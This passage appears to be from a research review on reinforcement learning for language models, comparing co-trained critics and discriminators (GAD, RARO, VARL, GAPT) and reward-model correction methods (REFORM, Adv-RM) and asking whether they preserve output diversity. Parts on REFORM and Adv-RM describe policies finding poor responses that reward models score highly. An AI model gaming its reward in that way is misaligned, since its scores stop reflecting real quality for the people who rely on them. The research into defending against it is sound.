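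Neither the experiments with GAD nor those with the version that uses old outputs measured diversity in language. Ma and colleagues generated each test answer by taking the most likely token at every step, which gives the same answer each time for a given prompt. Their gains could have come from better answers of the same kind, a wider range of answers, or an even narrower range of more reliable answers.

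In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) found an even larger benefit from training the critic on old outputs. In RARO, their method, one language model acts as both policy and critic. The critic reasons about an expert's answer and the policy's answer, then either picks out the expert's or declares a tie. Both roles train by reinforcement learning, and the critic trains on a store of all past answers. Without this store, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on maths problems fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, the largest drop from removing any one part of the method. In poetry, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with RARO wrote poems that beat the expert's in 25.0% of comparisons, against 5.9% after supervised fine-tuning.

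RARO's main results measure accuracy and judged quality, but one of them gives indirect evidence of variety among responses to the same prompt. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote 16 solutions to each maths problem and the critic chose one in a knockout tournament, accuracy rose to 53.6%. Choosing between solutions could not have helped if all 16 had reached the same answer, so the model must still have produced more than one answer to many of the problems. Cai and colleagues found a similar rate of improvement for a model trained with a fixed checking program, so there is no sign that co-training preserved more variety than a fixed reward. The differences between solutions could also be mistakes rather than different correct methods.

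### Refresh without anchor data

Developers can also correct a reward model without teaching it to recognise the policy's outputs. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, did this with a method called REFORM, which searches for responses that a reward model scores wrongly:

1. Take the 5% of human comparisons that the reward model fits best, since these have a strong influence on its training.
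2. To find good responses with low scores, start from a model trained on human preferences. At each step, choose from its most likely tokens one that lowers the reward.
3. To find bad responses with high scores, do the reverse with a model trained on flipped preferences.
4. Keep a new response only if the reward model ranks it on the wrong side of the original response it should beat or lose to.
5. Add the corrected pairs to the original data and train a new reward model.

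The new reward models were, on average, more robust to changes such as padding or misspelt harmful words. Their accuracy on ordinary comparisons fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other.

Pathmanathan and Huang then trained policies with the old and new reward models and drew 16 responses to each prompt, which directly measures the variety of responses to the same prompt. With PPO, the new reward model led to slightly more variety in wording and slightly less in meaning. With DPO, where the reward model chose the preferred response in each training pair, both kinds of variety fell slightly. These small differences could be noise, but they are consistent with the theory that correcting a reward model's mistakes does not by itself make a policy more varied.

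REFORM only partly tests refreshing the reward model, because the reward model changed once, before the policy began to train, and the new examples came from a search rather than from the policy's own recent outputs. Adv-RM, from *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), is closer to a contest between two networks. It trains a separate policy to find poor responses that get high scores, then adds them to the reward model's data as bad examples. Both methods aim to correct the reward model's mistakes about quality, so a good response keeps its high score even if the policy gives it every time.

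### What the comparisons leave open

The experiments differ in how often the scorer changed, what they compared it with and whether they measured diversity:

| Method | Updates to the scorer | Main control | Variety measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| VARL | When accuracy falls below 80% | Fixed judge, no discriminator | Across prompts |
| GAPT | 67 in 1,000 policy updates | Fixed rewards, no discriminator | Across melodies |
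| GAD | Every batch | Frozen discriminator | Only in a toy test |
| GAD with old outputs | Every batch | GAD with new outputs only | None |
| RARO | Every batch | Other training methods | None in the main results |
| REFORM | Once, before policy training | Original reward model | Within a prompt |

VARL and GAPT both preserved diversity, but their controls lacked both a discriminator that keeps learning and human examples during reinforcement learning. The human examples might have helped even if the discriminator had stayed frozen. In theory, a frozen discriminator could preserve the diversity of human data if the KL penalty were strong enough. Li and colleagues preserved much of a model's ability in other subjects without a discriminator, by mixing the model's own earlier answers into training. GAPT's discriminator changed only 27 times in the last 800 policy updates, so it is unclear how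 much those changes contributed to GAPT's benefit.

Adding a discriminator's reward to a judge's can also preserve diversity because the policy may then optimise the judge's reward less strongly. A larger KL penalty or stopping training earlier might have a similar effect. GAPT's result is harder to explain this way because its harmony was higher than the control's. VARL's win rate was slightly lower than RLVR's, so weaker optimisation could account for some of its extra variety.

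None of the co-training experiments used a reward model trained on human preferences as its task reward. VARL used a language-model judge, GAPT used networks that score harmony, and GAD and RARO had no separate task reward. In most cases, the policies also had only one anchor response per prompt. The results are therefore evidence about adding a discriminator to reinforcement learning, and only indirect evidence about refreshing the reward model in RLHF.

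No experiment seems to have compared frozen and co-trained scorers and also counted the different answers each policy gives to the same prompt. A suitable experiment would train four policies from the same SFT model, all with a reward model trained on human preferences. The reward model would stay frozen for the first policy and be updated on new preference labels for the second. The third and fourth policies would use the frozen reward model plus a discriminator, which would stay frozen for the third and keep training for the fourth. Comparing the third and fourth would show what updating the discriminator adds beyond the anchor data.

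The researchers would need to draw many responses to each prompt, count the distinct good ones, and compare the policies at several temperatures and values of β. They would also need several human responses per prompt to know how much variety to aim for. Some suitable data already exist, since Reddit's writing prompts often attract many stories. Recording each policy's most common answer throughout training would show whether the policy cycles between answers or settles on one. The compute needed would be modest by the standards of AI development, since GAD took about 30 hours on 16 H100 processors to train a 14-billion-parameter student.
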